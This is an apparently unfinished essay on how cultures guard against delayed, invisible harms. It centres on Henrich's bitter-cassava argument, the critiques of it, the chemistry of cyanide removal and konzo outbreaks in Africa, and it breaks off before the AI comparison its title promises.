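# How cultures come to guard against delayed, invisible harms, and whether AI could be handled the same way

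## How a population can hold knowledge that none of its members has

Cultural evolution is change in how common different practices and beliefs are in a population, as people learn from one another, vary what they have learned and keep some versions rather than others. Researchers use the idea to explain, among other things, why traditional practices sometimes work better than the people who follow them can account for. Suppose a cook has learned from her mother to prepare a staple root over several days, with a long soak that removes a small amount of poison. The root tastes the same without the soak, and nobody who eats it unsoaked falls ill that year. The damage appears a decade later, in some of the eaters, and resembles other illnesses. Soaking takes time and water, so each cook has a reason to skip it and no experience that warns her against doing so. Yet steps of this kind have lasted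 for many generations in some places. The most commonly cited example is the processing of bitter cassava in the northwest Amazon.

The poison in this story does delayed, invisible harm, meaning damage that appears long after the act that causes it and that an individual cannot readily trace to that act. The soak is causally opaque, which means its users do not know why it works. *How should people approach traditions?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, describes opacity as dangerous because people who see no function in a step feel tempted to remove it.

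Opacity is a matter of degree. The anthropologists Dan Sperber and Robert Boyd belong to rival schools of thought about culture, but Sperber recalls them agreeing that people only partly understand what they do and why they do it. He describes this in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a Cognition and Culture post about a meeting of the two camps. Hadza bow-makers in East Africa, for example, understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others when interviewed.

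A delayed, invisible harm may still come with an immediate cue, such as bitterness or acute sickness, that people can act on instead. If the unsoaked root had tasted bitter, most of the puzzle would disappear, because the cook would soak it to improve the taste and be protected as a side effect. *Bitter taste receptors*, an article on the genetics of taste, treats bitterness as an important gauge of food safety and cassava as the model example. So before crediting a tradition with hidden wisdom, it is worth checking whether people could have learned the practice from taste or acute sickness.

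### How practices pass from person to person

Copying by itself adds no knowledge to a population. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) explains why with an evolutionary model in which some individuals put effort into learning from the environment, while others imitate and avoid that effort. In an example with invented numbers, the right behaviour is worth 10 and the effort of working it out subtracts 3, so a learner ends up with 7. While imitators are rare, they mostly copy learners, get nearly 10, and multiply. As they multiply, they copy one another in longer and longer chains, and because the environment changes, behaviour copied through a long chain is more often out of date. Imitators keep spreading until they get the right behaviour only 70 per cent of the time. They then average 7 as well, so the population does exactly as well as it did before there were any imitators.

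Boyd and colleagues conclude that social learning improves a population's fit to its surroundings only if something in the process also creates or filters information. A protective practice therefore depends on information about the harm entering at some point, and the routes of transmission differ mainly in where that happens.

Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents, as when a daughter soaks the root because her mother did. If the children of careless cooks die young, they don't pass on their parents' recipe, so it disappears even if nobody notices that it is harmful.

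Payoff-biased imitation means copying people who are visibly doing better, without needing to know which of their practices is responsible. Boyd and colleagues give the example of an uncle whose bow shoots farther than yours. His bow is thicker and less tapered, and he attaches the sinew with a different plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait increases the range. As long as the better plait reliably goes with longer range, it spreads, and the useless features only add noise.

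Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people others defer to, as when a young cook watches the woman the other cooks consult. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, calls this deference a second-order cue. A newcomer who cannot yet judge skill can still see who everyone else pays attention to. The cue takes little effort to use, but it can be no more reliable than the judgment of the people who were already paying attention.

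Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the majority practice more often than its share of the population would predict. If seven cooks in ten soak the root, more than seven newcomers in ten take up soaking.

Cultural group selection works on whole communities. A practice spreads because groups with it outlast or outgrow groups without it, or because groups without it copy their more successful neighbours. Villages that soak the root keep more healthy adults, and nearby villages that don't soak it either dwindle or adopt the practice. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner on a similar idea. He thought that a practice begins with an individual who finds it rewarding, but that the culture evolves because of the practice's effect on the group, not its reward to any member.

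Cultural attraction differs from all of these because it concerns how practices change as people pass them on. They tend to drift towards forms that people find intuitive or memorable. Tellers of a folktale forget the same awkward details and fill the gaps in similar ways, so their versions cluster around one that is easy to remember. A recipe could change like this too, losing a step that seems pointless and gaining one that feels cleansing.

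### What makes a practice arise and what keeps it in place

How a protective practice began and why people have kept it are separate questions that call for different evidence, but discussions of tradition often treat them as one.

Conformity can preserve soaking once most cooks do it, but it works against the first cook who tries it. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if conformity dominated human learning, small innovations would never spread, however useful. Habit has a similar effect. According to *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection*, participants in social learning experiments most often keep doing what they did before rather than copy someone or try something new.

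Neither force depends on whether a practice is beneficial. Both would preserve a useless or harmful step just as well. Doctors practiced bloodletting for two thousand years, so a practice's age alone proves little. An ethnographer's report that elders enforce a taboo, or that young women learn it from respected older women, is evidence of how the taboo persists, but it doesn't show where the taboo came from.

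A case with a recorded origin looks quite different. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Inuit of West Greenland began fitting keels to their kayaks. When firearms arrived, hunters found that the kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed, and then fastened a partly submerged board to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, made poor versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The board worked there, and hunters improved it in small steps over the next fifty years.

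This case supports more than one explanation. Prestige, accident and gradual refinement all played a part, but so did a man who had diagnosed a problem and was testing solutions to it. Every hunter could also tell the same day whether his boat held its course.

Morin, a defender of cultural attraction, argues in a reply to reviewers of his book *How Traditions Live and Die* that the same cognitive mechanisms underlie both innovation and the preservation of traditions. If people find an idea compelling enough to invent, they will probably find it compelling enough to keep. That seems plausible for a healing ritual, but less so for a tedious kitchen chore with no visible result.

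Whether the protection lasts also depends on circumstances staying the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that a technique learned without its rationale keeps working while the situation is unchanged, but that someone who must adapt it to new materials or a new environment will often need to know why it worked. A people that moves or loses its usual water supply can therefore lose the protection even if it still respects tradition.

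### Rival accounts of practices that nobody understands

Henrich, Boyd and Richerson hold that selective copying builds practices that go beyond what any of their users understands. People copy elements from several successful people, recombine them, and pass on the result without needing to know why it works. Their account also explains why the sceptical cook keeps soaking. In their models, when most individuals cannot solve a problem from what they observe, natural selection favours a tendency to follow common practice even when one's own observations suggest something else would be better.

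Some of their best evidence comes from cases where knowledge stopped being passed on. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these tools existed but could not recreate them, and they started using them again as soon as Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862. I take this as strong evidence that individuals cannot easily reinvent what a population knows.

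 It bears less directly on delayed harm, because the Polar Inuit felt the lack of those tools every hunting season.

Evidence that people do not understand their own practices is more mixed. Henrich reports that cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize, which prevents a deficiency disease, told interviewers that the ash was just their "custom". In a laboratory experiment, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had chains of participants improve a wheel that rolls down a track, and concluded that improving a technology does not require understanding how it works (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*). But *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* notes that another study with the same set-up found that understanding the wheel sped up improvement. *Human socio-technical evolution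 through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that the participants had all learned some physics at school and could form ideas about how the wheel worked.

Boyd and colleagues also concede that people who tend to adopt common practices without understanding them will adopt bad ones too, provided that these are not obviously false or harmful. These can include practices whose harm takes ten years to appear.

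Sperber, Morin, Hugo Mercier and others doubt that people copy so trustingly. On their view, learners rebuild a practice from what they see and hear, keeping what makes sense or appeals to them. One dispute concerns children, who will faithfully copy a pointless tap on a box before opening it. Henrich's school takes this as a sign that human minds are built to absorb culture. Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, replies that the effect appears reliably only when the adult performs the action in a communicative way. The child then presumes, as any listener would, that the adult is showing something useful. If that is right, steps with no obvious purpose spread best when somebody deliberately teaches them. Appeal can also mislead learners. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, found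 that inefficient solutions persisted when they looked right, even though participants mostly copied high scorers.

Others credit observation and reasoning that outsiders failed to record. A cook who answers "it is our custom" may know nothing more, or may see no point in explaining herself to a visitor, and her great-grandmother may have known more. A related academic view is the "cognitive niche" of the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who trace human success to reasoning about cause and effect. *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit* describes a more recent version, in which social learning merely "catalyzes" the technical reasoning of individuals. The weakness of crediting unrecorded reasoning is that it is hard to test for and can be supposed behind any practice.

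In *Reason isn't magic*, an essay on the cassava story, Hoffman argues that people who drop a laborious step may be accepting some risk in exchange for time and food, so a shorter recipe does not show that reason failed them. He also objects that cassava was chosen as an example because reasoning would struggle to notice the harm. These are fair warnings against general verdicts on reason and tradition, but they do not address the narrower question of how people cope with harms that are hard to notice by reasoning.

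### Why delay is hard for every account

Selective copying works only if learners can see the link between a practice and success when they choose whom to copy. If the harm takes ten years to appear, a cook who skips the soak has more free time and no symptoms until then, so copying whoever seems to be doing well would at first spread the wrong recipe. Saral and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that noisy or delayed payoffs slow improvement because individuals struggle to judge how well a solution works. Their own experiment gave participants a score after every trial, so it cannot show what a delay of years would do.

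Attraction works no better. A soak with no perceptible effect has little appeal, so one would expect it to be gradually lost as people pass the method on. It might survive by luck if an idea about dirt or purity happened to favour soaking. Reasoning depends on what Pinker calls "feedback in the lifetime of individuals", but a lifetime has room for few ten-year trials, and other events during each trial make its result hard to interpret.

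Vertical transmission and cultural group selection can work without anyone connecting the harm to its cause, but they work slowly, through deaths and failed communities. Vertical transmission also doesn't guard against harms that strike after people have raised their children, because careless cooks then leave as many descendants to carry on their recipes as careful cooks do.

An immediate cue makes the problem easier on any of these accounts, but only for the part of the harm that it reveals. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* claims that small amounts of cyanide in cassava do serious long-term damage at levels too low to taste. If so, a cook who stops processing cassava when the bitterness is gone has removed only part of the danger and cannot detect the rest. The amount of danger that remains determines how much a theory of blind cultural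 learning has to explain.

Deciding between the accounts in a particular case therefore depends on the answers to some fairly plain questions:

- How long was the delay between the act and the harm? An attentive person may connect events a few weeks apart. Over decades that becomes very unlikely.
- Was there an immediate cue, and would someone who followed it have been safe from the delayed harm as well?
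- Who paid? Harm to a practitioner's young children can remove a practice through vertical transmission, while harm to the practitioner in old age hardly can. If a stranger pays, the practitioner may go on prospering.
- How many generations lived with the harm, and how many separate groups faced it? One group over two generations gives selection very little to choose between.
- What happened? Protection may have arisen and lasted, arisen and then disappeared, or never come at all. The failures matter as much as the successes, since almost any theory of traditional wisdom looks good when the only traditions on the list are ones that worked.

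## Cassava processing in the northwest Amazon

Cassava, also known as manioc or yuca, is a tropical shrub with starchy roots. Indigenous farmers domesticated it about 10,000 years ago on the southern edge of the Amazon basin, and it is now a staple for hundreds of millions of people. Every variety contains cyanogens, compounds that release hydrogen cyanide when the plant's cells break. Growers call varieties with low levels in the root "sweet" and those with high levels "bitter". Levels in fresh roots range continuously from under 10 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram to over 500, and researchers usually draw the line between sweet and bitter at 100. Sweet roots are safe to eat after simple boiling or roasting, but bitter roots need much more processing.

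The Tukanoans, a group of Indigenous peoples in the Colombian Amazon, live mainly on bitter cassava, although they also have sweet varieties. Darna Dufour, an anthropologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, has studied how Tukanoan women prepare bitter cassava and how much cyanide remains in it as they work. Henrich drew on her research in his book *The Secret of Our Success*.

### How the root poisons people

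An intact root contains almost no free cyanide. The plant stores cyanide in a harmless form, about 95 per cent of it as linamarin, a compound of cyanide and sugar. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2019), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, describes how damage to the root releases hydrogen cyanide. Linamarin sits in compartments inside each cell, and linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down, sits in the cell walls. Grating or chewing brings the two into contact, and linamarase splits linamarin into glucose and acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. That last step happens by itself, though another enzyme in the plant speeds it up. One gram of linamarin yields about 109 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide.

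Hydrogen cyanide is easy to remove once it is free, because it dissolves in water and evaporates, but freeing it is harder. Heat destroys linamarase, so a cook who puts a whole bitter root straight into boiling water stops the reaction early and leaves much of the linamarin in the food. Gut bacteria can then break down the linamarin and release cyanide inside the body. Effective methods therefore damage the root before heating it. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* rates pounding or crushing as the best way to remove linamarin, and notes that results depend on the order of the steps and often on how long they take.

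Cyanide prevents cells from using oxygen, which harms the brain and heart first. According to the 2025 review *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods*, a high dose can cause symptoms such as nausea, vomiting, dizziness and headache within minutes, and can be fatal. Schrenk and colleagues put the lethal dose at 0.5 to 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

Chronic poisoning comes from much smaller amounts of cyanide over a long period. Researchers have linked it to goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, and to several nerve disorders, including the leg paralysis konzo, though they do not know exactly how cyanide contributes to the nerve damage. The body converts cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less toxic and leaves in the urine. According to the development network ECHOcommunity, this conversion requires sulphur from dietary protein. Without enough protein,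 the body cannot convert cyanide properly, so the same piece of bread can be more dangerous to one person than to another.

### The Tukanoan procedure

The excerpt from Henrich's book on the University of Notre Dame page gives the steps in order:

1. The women scrape the roots and grate them.
2. They wash the gratings and separate them into liquid, starch and fibre.
3. They boil the liquid and serve it as a drink.
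4. They leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days.
5. They bake the starch and fibre into bread.

Each step helps remove cyanide. Scraping takes off the outer layer, which is the most poisonous part. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* describes bitter roots with 650 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in the peel and 310 in the flesh. Grating breaks open the cells, so linamarase starts to break down linamarin and release cyanide. Washing carries dissolved cyanogens into the liquid, and boiling the liquid drives off the cyanide that has formed there. While the starch and fibre stand, linamarase and microbes break down more of the remaining linamarin. Baking then drives off more of the free cyanide.

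Cooks in northern Brazil treat the liquid with similar care. They let the starch settle out, may ferment the rest for up to 24 hours, and then cook it to make a broth called tucupi. *Total and Free Hydrogen Cyanide Content and Profile of Bioactive Amines*, a 2023 study of the broth, reports that fermentation affects its flavour and texture and helps preserve it.

Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages of the Tukanoan process. *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin's critique of Henrich's use of the case, reports that it fell at every stage and ended up negligible. Dufour's 1989 results indicate that Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of the cyanogens. The remaining 1 to 3 per cent could still matter to people who eat little besides cassava, because they eat a lot of it.

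### A day's ration with and without the standing period

ECHOcommunity estimates that an adult with no other food eats about 1.5 kilograms of fresh cassava a day. If peeled bitter root contains 310 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, that much of it raw contains 465 milligrams. This is more than twice the highest lethal dose in the published range, which is 210 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult.

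If the full procedure removes 98 per cent, about 9 milligrams remain. The amount in bread baked without the two-day wait depends on how much the wait removes. If, for illustration, the starch and fibre still held 5 per cent of the original cyanogens when the wait began, and baking removed none of that, the bread would contain about 23 milligrams.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allows up to 10 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of cassava flour, or 5 milligrams in half a kilogram. Schrenk and colleagues use an acute reference dose of 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 1.2 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. An acute reference dose is the amount a person can take in over a short period without appreciable risk.

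| Preparation | Cyanogens left | Cyanide in a day's ration | Multiple of the Codex amount | Multiple of the acute reference dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw, peeled | 100% | 465 mg | 93 | about 390 |
| Baked without standing (assumed) | 5% | 23 mg | 4.7 | 19 |
| Full procedure | 2% | 9 mg | 1.9 | 7.8 |

These multiples overstate the danger, because people don't eat a day's bread in one sitting, some of the cyanide may stay bound as linamarin, and the reference dose includes a wide safety margin. The bigger problem is that both limits stand in for a limit on chronic exposure. Schrenk and colleagues tried to set one but concluded that there was too little evidence. There is no agreed safe amount for chronic exposure, which causes the harm that matters most to Henrich's argument.

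The arithmetic still shows that the standing period could be guarding people against an invisible harm only within a narrow range of residual cyanide. With these roots, each percentage point of the cyanide left in the bread adds about 4.7 milligrams to the day's intake. The lowest published lethal dose for this adult is 30 milligrams, or about 6.5 per cent. If the starch and fibre held much more than that before standing, families who baked early would risk acute poisoning and would find out within hours. If they held only 1 or 2 per cent, skipping the wait would make little difference.

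### Why Henrich thinks no individual could have worked it out

Henrich argues that a girl learning to prepare cassava could not easily discover the danger for herself. She has probably never seen anyone with chronic cyanide poisoning, because the method prevents it. Even if the method worked badly and swollen necks were common, she would have trouble connecting them to cassava, since most people would have eaten it for years without apparent effect.

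According to Henrich, boiling bitter cassava roots removes or reduces their bitterness and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, but leaves enough cyanide to cause chronic disease. He imagines a self-reliant mother who decides that the long processing must be meant to remove the bitter taste. She tries dropping some steps and finds that a much shorter method removes it. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day processing cassava, so the shorter method gives her much more time for her children. Her experiments mislead her because her family starts to fall ill only years or decades later.

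Henrich concludes that individual learning does not pay here. A mother does better to trust the recipe she inherited.

The example of the imagined mother is an argument about why the recipe has lasted. It doesn't explain how people arrived at the recipe, because the mother inherits a complete procedure and can only make it worse. To explain the recipe's origin, Henrich relies on people copying healthier and more successful families, which is hard to do when the illness takes years to appear.

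She could take either of two shortcuts. If she boiled the roots whole and skipped everything else, she would have no bread or starch, and her family would notice at the first meal. She could also grate, wash and separate the roots as usual but bake the same day instead of waiting. Only this second shortcut tests whether people follow the last step on faith. Boiling has little to do with that test, because in the Tukanoan procedure the women boil only the liquid.

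Boiled bitter roots may still taste bitter. People have a bitter-taste receptor that responds to the class of compounds that includes linamarin, and boiling leaves much of the linamarin in place. Henrich writes that boiling will "remove or reduce" the bitterness. If boiling only reduces it, the mother would still have a warning, although a faint one that she might get used to.

### Whether people wait because the bread tastes better

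Mercier and Morin accept that the early steps are an impressive cultural achievement that would be hard for one person to invent. But they think faith isn't needed to explain these steps, because they make cassava less bitter and stop it from making people sick. As for the remaining step, the standing period, they suspected that people might simply prefer the result, so they emailed Dufour to ask.

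She told them that the wait improves fermentation, which makes the bread taste more like sourdough and gives it a more bread-like texture, and that people like both. She also said that people often commented on how well a particular woman made bread. A woman who baked too early would therefore get worse bread and might hear about it the same day. Such immediate feedback could maintain the practice of waiting even if no one knew about cyanide.

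Dufour's reply also affects how to read Henrich's figure of a quarter of a woman's day spent processing cassava. She described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort". The quarter of a day goes mostly on scraping, grating and washing, which have obvious benefits. Even these steps do more than remove poison, since people can put sweet cassava through them to make bread or flour that keeps. Cassava roots spoil quickly after harvest, so a household that wanted a store of food would have to do much of this work anyway.

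Taste could guide people to safe processing only if it led them to wait long enough. Sourness does not itself remove cyanide. Acid makes acetone cyanohydrin more stable, so it may slow the release of cyanide until the heat of baking. If sour bread is safer, it is because souring and the breakdown of linamarin both take time. If the bread tastes right after one day but the cyanide takes two days to fall, taste explains why people wait one day but not why they wait two.

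Mercier and Morin also concede that the Tukanoans might have kept up the wait out of conformity and come to like sour bread as a result. Dufour wrote that "there is a strong cultural preference for that taste", and people often learn to prefer the food they grew up with. Mercier and Morin suggest giving people from various cultures bread made with and without the wait to see whether most of them prefer the rested kind. If people who had never eaten cassava bread preferred it too, an appealing taste could have drawn the first cooks to the practice. If only people raised on rested bread preferred it, either explanation could be true.

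*Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (Wilson and Dufour 2017), a study of why the Tukanoans grow poisonous varieties of cassava, included taste tests with Tukanoans. Tests within one culture cannot separate an acquired taste from a widely shared one, so the comparison between cultures would still be needed. Measuring the cyanide in each sample of bread would also help. The *Ethnohistoric review of amylolytic fermentation in Amazonia* notes that the only in-depth analyses of traditional cassava preparation have dealt with detoxification. This focus makes it easy to overlook what else the recipe does for the people who use it.

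Even an acquired taste, however, weakens Henrich's argument about the present. A cook who waits because she likes sour bread, and because her neighbours will judge her by it, is not acting on blind faith, even if her ancestors were. Taste is a weaker explanation of how the practice began, because there is no record that people preferred sour bread at the time.

### Whether observation and reasoning could explain the recipe

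Some online critics of Henrich's argument go further than Mercier and Morin. They think people worked out the recipe through careful observation and experiment, and passed it on with at least some of the reasons. Acute cassava poisoning is easy to notice. In one documented outbreak, dizziness and vomiting began four to six hours after the meal. Farmers could also see which roots animals and insects left alone, and, on this view, people who maintained sweet and bitter varieties for thousands of years must have known how they differed.

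This account plausibly explains most of the procedure. Someone who knows that bitter roots make people ill has a reason to try grating and washing them, and can find out the same evening whether it helped. She does not need to understand the chemistry. If she believes that the poison is in the juice and that squeezing it out makes the rest safe, her theory is good enough to help her improve her method.

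It explains the removal of the residue much less well. The critics' evidence all concerns acute poisoning or differences between varieties, and none of it would show a cook that bread which tastes good and makes nobody sick still contains too much cyanide to eat every day for ten years. She might have waited longer as a precaution, reasoning that if some washing and waiting removed poison, more would remove more of it. This would be sensible and would take her past the point where her senses could guide her, but there is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

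Hoffman's point that people may accept some risk to save labour applies better to the early steps than to this one, because letting the dough stand takes hardly any labour. A cook who skips this step eats sooner, which matters when food is short but matters less in a household that has bread at different stages of preparation.

Together, these objections narrow Henrich's case. Taste, acute sickness and the need for food that keeps give people everyday reasons for nearly everything they do to the roots. Blind cultural learning is needed to explain only the length of the wait, or whatever part of it goes beyond what taste requires.

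### Why people grow poisonous roots at all

Tukanoan women could avoid the problem by growing sweet cassava, but Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, found that bitter varieties yielded more than sweet ones, both across ten Tukanoan gardens and in a control garden. They thought the most likely reason was better resistance to disease or insects. Experiments with a burrowing bug that attacks the roots support this, since high cyanide levels poisoned the bugs and stopped them from developing, although some insects that specialise in cassava are unaffected. Bitter cassava also grows well in poor soil, and farmers can leave the roots in the ground until they need them.

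The women themselves don't talk much about yield. In their 2017 chapter, Wilson and Dufour report that women choose a variety mainly for the food they plan to make from it, and suggest that people can ignore yield today because earlier growers already selected varieties that produced enough. Mercier and Morin add that bitter varieties are sweeter than the others after processing, which would be another reason to grow them, and one a cook could notice at once.

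Here too, a practice has a more obvious advantage that people mention and another that they rarely mention. That doesn't mean they have never noticed it. In other interviews, cassava farmers have said that they prefer bitter varieties because pests damage them less. Which advantage people mention first depends on their current worries and on what the interviewer asks.

People may have begun processing cassava before they grew bitter varieties, rather than starting with dangerous roots and gradually learning to make them safe. According to one hypothesis, drawn from archaeology and ecology, the first cultivated varieties were sweet. As people settled in larger villages, they began grating and drying the roots to make food that would keep, which also happened to remove cyanogens. Roots with more cyanide then did the eater no harm and did better in the field. Farmers kept replanting the most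 productive plants, so the crop became more poisonous over many generations.

If this is right, the main steps need not have begun as a defence against cyanide. People would have had a visible reason to process the roots from the start, and safety would have been a side effect that let them grow a more dangerous and more productive crop. The roots may also have become more poisonous slowly enough for cooks to adjust, at least while bitterness or sickness warned them. The hypothesis would not explain how they knew to deal with an increase they could neither taste nor feel.

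It is also unproven. As of 2010, researchers had not compared enough varieties from across Amazonia to establish how sweet and bitter cassava are related, and they had no measurements of cyanide in the wild ancestor's roots. If that ancestor was already highly toxic, detoxification may have been necessary from the beginning.

### How much of the protection comes from the recipe

Henrich cites as evidence that the recipe works that societies in the Americas have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years and show no sign of chronic cyanide poisoning. In parts of Africa, chronic disease from cassava is a serious problem. But Henrich is inferring the recipe's effect from the health of whole populations, which also differ in other ways.

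Many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and researchers have found residues in cassava foods from both continents. The 2026 review *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* reports that traditional fermentation reduces cyanogens by more than 90 per cent, and does not limit this to Amazonia. Diet may account for some of the difference in health. People along Amazonian rivers eat a lot of fish, which supplies both the sulphur needed to detoxify cyanide and the iodine that protects against goitre. ECHOcommunity quotes the observation that people also eat considerable amounts of fish in parts of the Congo basin and southern India where cassava has long been the main staple. Some of Henrich's critics have conjectured that Amazonian peoples evolved a greater ability to eliminate cyanide.

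Measuring thiocyanate in the blood or urine of Tukanoans would help distinguish between these explanations. A low level would suggest that little cyanide enters the body and that the recipe provides most of the protection. A high level in healthy people would suggest that cyanide does enter the body and that their diet helps them cope with it. As of 2010, specialists had found no South American study that had measured these levels.

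Gold mining and changes in land use have added to the mercury in Amazonian rivers, raising doubts about whether the fish are safe to eat. If families eat less fish and do not replace the protein, they could lose part of their protection against cyanide even if they follow the traditional cassava recipe exactly.

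## Konzo in Africa: how drought, war and trade undo a safe practice

Portuguese traders brought cassava from Brazil to the coast of west-central Africa in the sixteenth century, and it reached much of the interior and the east only in the eighteenth and nineteenth. African farmers have therefore had a few hundred years to learn to process the root, compared with thousands for Amazonians. Some villages that depend on it suffer from konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs that researchers link to poorly processed bitter cassava and a diet short of protein. In one of the best-studied outbreaks, families had a processing method that worked but cut it short, so not knowing a safe method doesn't explain that outbreak.

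### Soaking, drying and fermenting

*Konzo*, a review of the disease by Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), lists the common African methods of processing cassava as soaking, sun-drying, heap fermentation, and grating followed by roasting. In heap fermentation, cooks pile up the roots and let microbes soften them. The choice of method depends partly on water. Where it is scarce, as in much of northern Mozambique and Tanzania, people mostly sun-dry the roots or ferment them in heaps, while soaking is usual in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On Idjwi, an island in Lake Kivu in the east of that country, residents described a ten-day procedure in which they dry the roots in the sun for four days, ferment them in a heap for three and dry them for three more (Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*).

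For *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling visited villages in two regions of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in September 1989. Konzo was common in Bandundu, but nobody had reported an outbreak in Bas-Zaire. Women in Bas-Zaire soaked unpeeled cassava roots for four or five nights in a fish pond, or for six to ten days in a river. They then squeezed out the water, left the roots overnight, pounded them, removed the fibres and cooked the mash in leaf packets to make chikwangue, which keeps for up to a week. In Bandundu people ate fufu, a stiff porridge made from cassava flour. For generations the women there had soaked the roots for four or five nights, pounded them, squeezed the mash into balls and dried the balls for at least four days.

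Soaking does the work that grating does in the Tukanoan procedure, because the cells break down as the root ferments and softens.

### A sudden paralysis that people blamed on other things

Konzo usually develops in less than a week in someone who seemed healthy, and sometimes starts during a long walk or heavy work. The legs stiffen, and after those first days the paralysis neither worsens nor heals. Most patients are women of childbearing age and children over three. Gibb, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2015), in *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden*, pooled 753 patients from nine studies, of whom 63 per cent could walk unaided, 27 per cent needed one or two sticks, and 10 per cent could not walk. They estimated that about 21 per cent of people with konzo die of it. According to Baguma and colleagues, prevalence in affected areas is usually 1 to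 5 per cent but sometimes reaches 20.

Outbreaks occur among people whose diet is high in cyanogens and low in sulphur amino acids, the part of protein that the body uses to detoxify cyanide. Nzwalo and Cliff point out that the evidence that cyanide causes konzo comes mostly from comparisons between communities, and that no source of cyanide other than cassava is known to cause the same injury.

Konzo follows several weeks of toxic meals, a shorter delay than in Henrich's argument about cassava, where an imagined mother has years before her family falls ill. Badly processed cassava can also cause acute sickness the same day, so there is often an early warning. Even so, people did not readily connect the paralysis with food. In the Congo, "konzo" was the name of a fetish that hunters used with their traps to weaken an animal's legs, and people attributed the disease to sorcery or divine punishment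 brought on by misusing the fetish.

Doctors also had trouble identifying the cause, so it is hard to fault the villagers for missing it. When more than a thousand people fell ill in northern Mozambique in 1981, investigators first suspected a virus. In *Epidemic spastic paraparesis in Bandundu (Zaire)*, Carton, Kayembe and colleagues studied twenty cases, thought an infection likely and rejected dietary cyanide as an explanation. In Kahemba, in the south-west of the Congo, a suspected polio outbreak turned out to be konzo, which affected 237 people (Bonmarin, Nunga and Perea, *Konzo outbreak, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996*, 2002).

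Counts of the disease are poor. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases up to 2009, while unofficial reports put the number at 100,000 in the Congo alone in 2000. Gibb and colleagues estimate 0.9 new cases a year per 100,000 people in the affected countries, with a range of 0.04 to 1.8. They took the reported national rates, which ran from 0.043 to 0.179, and assumed that the true number of cases was between one and ten times the number reported. The 0.9 figure is the middle of the resulting range, so it depends heavily on that assumption. *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2022 paper, still uses it, and adds Zambia to the list of countries where konzo is endemic, making seven.

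### Drought and war

*Konzo and continuing cyanide intoxication from cassava in Mozambique* (2011) lists three large epidemics in the country: over 1,100 cases in 1981, over 600 in 1992 and 1993, and over 100 in 2005. Drought led to the first and last. In 1981 it left people with no food except cassava, especially the bitter varieties, according to *Mantakassa* (1984), a Ministry of Health report named after the local word for the disease.

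Drought also makes the root more toxic. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) reports that a cassava plant short of water makes two to four times its normal amount of linamarin, the main compound in it that releases cyanide. A cook who follows custom exactly can therefore serve a dangerous meal, because the custom is suited to roots grown in an ordinary year.

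Nhassico and colleagues report that villagers suffer acute poisoning during droughts and that many respond by switching from sun-drying to heap fermentation, which cuts the cyanide in the flour by about half. If the roots hold two to four times as much cyanide as usual, a family that switches still takes in between its normal amount and double that, which is too much to prevent konzo. This partial response is what one would expect from people guided by acute sickness, which may stop while the remaining cyanide is still high enough to do lasting damage.

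*Konzo associated with war in Mozambique* (Cliff, Nicala and colleagues, 1997) found a prevalence of 30 per 1,000 in one badly affected area. Communities had turned to bitter cassava as their staple during the fighting, and they shortened its processing. The epidemic lasted a year longer than the war. According to ENN's *Konzo Associated with War in Mozambique*, this was because families who came home in late 1992 could plant only cassava, as seed and tools for other crops were missing or came too late. In 1993 they had to dig up the roots early. Many peeled, pounded and dried them for a few hours, then made them into flour and ate it the same day. This could happen without anyone forgetting the safe method, because a family with nothing else to eat cannot wait for heaped cassava to ferment.

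Tanzania had reported 359 cases by 2009, and Nhassico and colleagues attribute its epidemics, like most of Mozambique's, to drought.

### A new road in Bandundu

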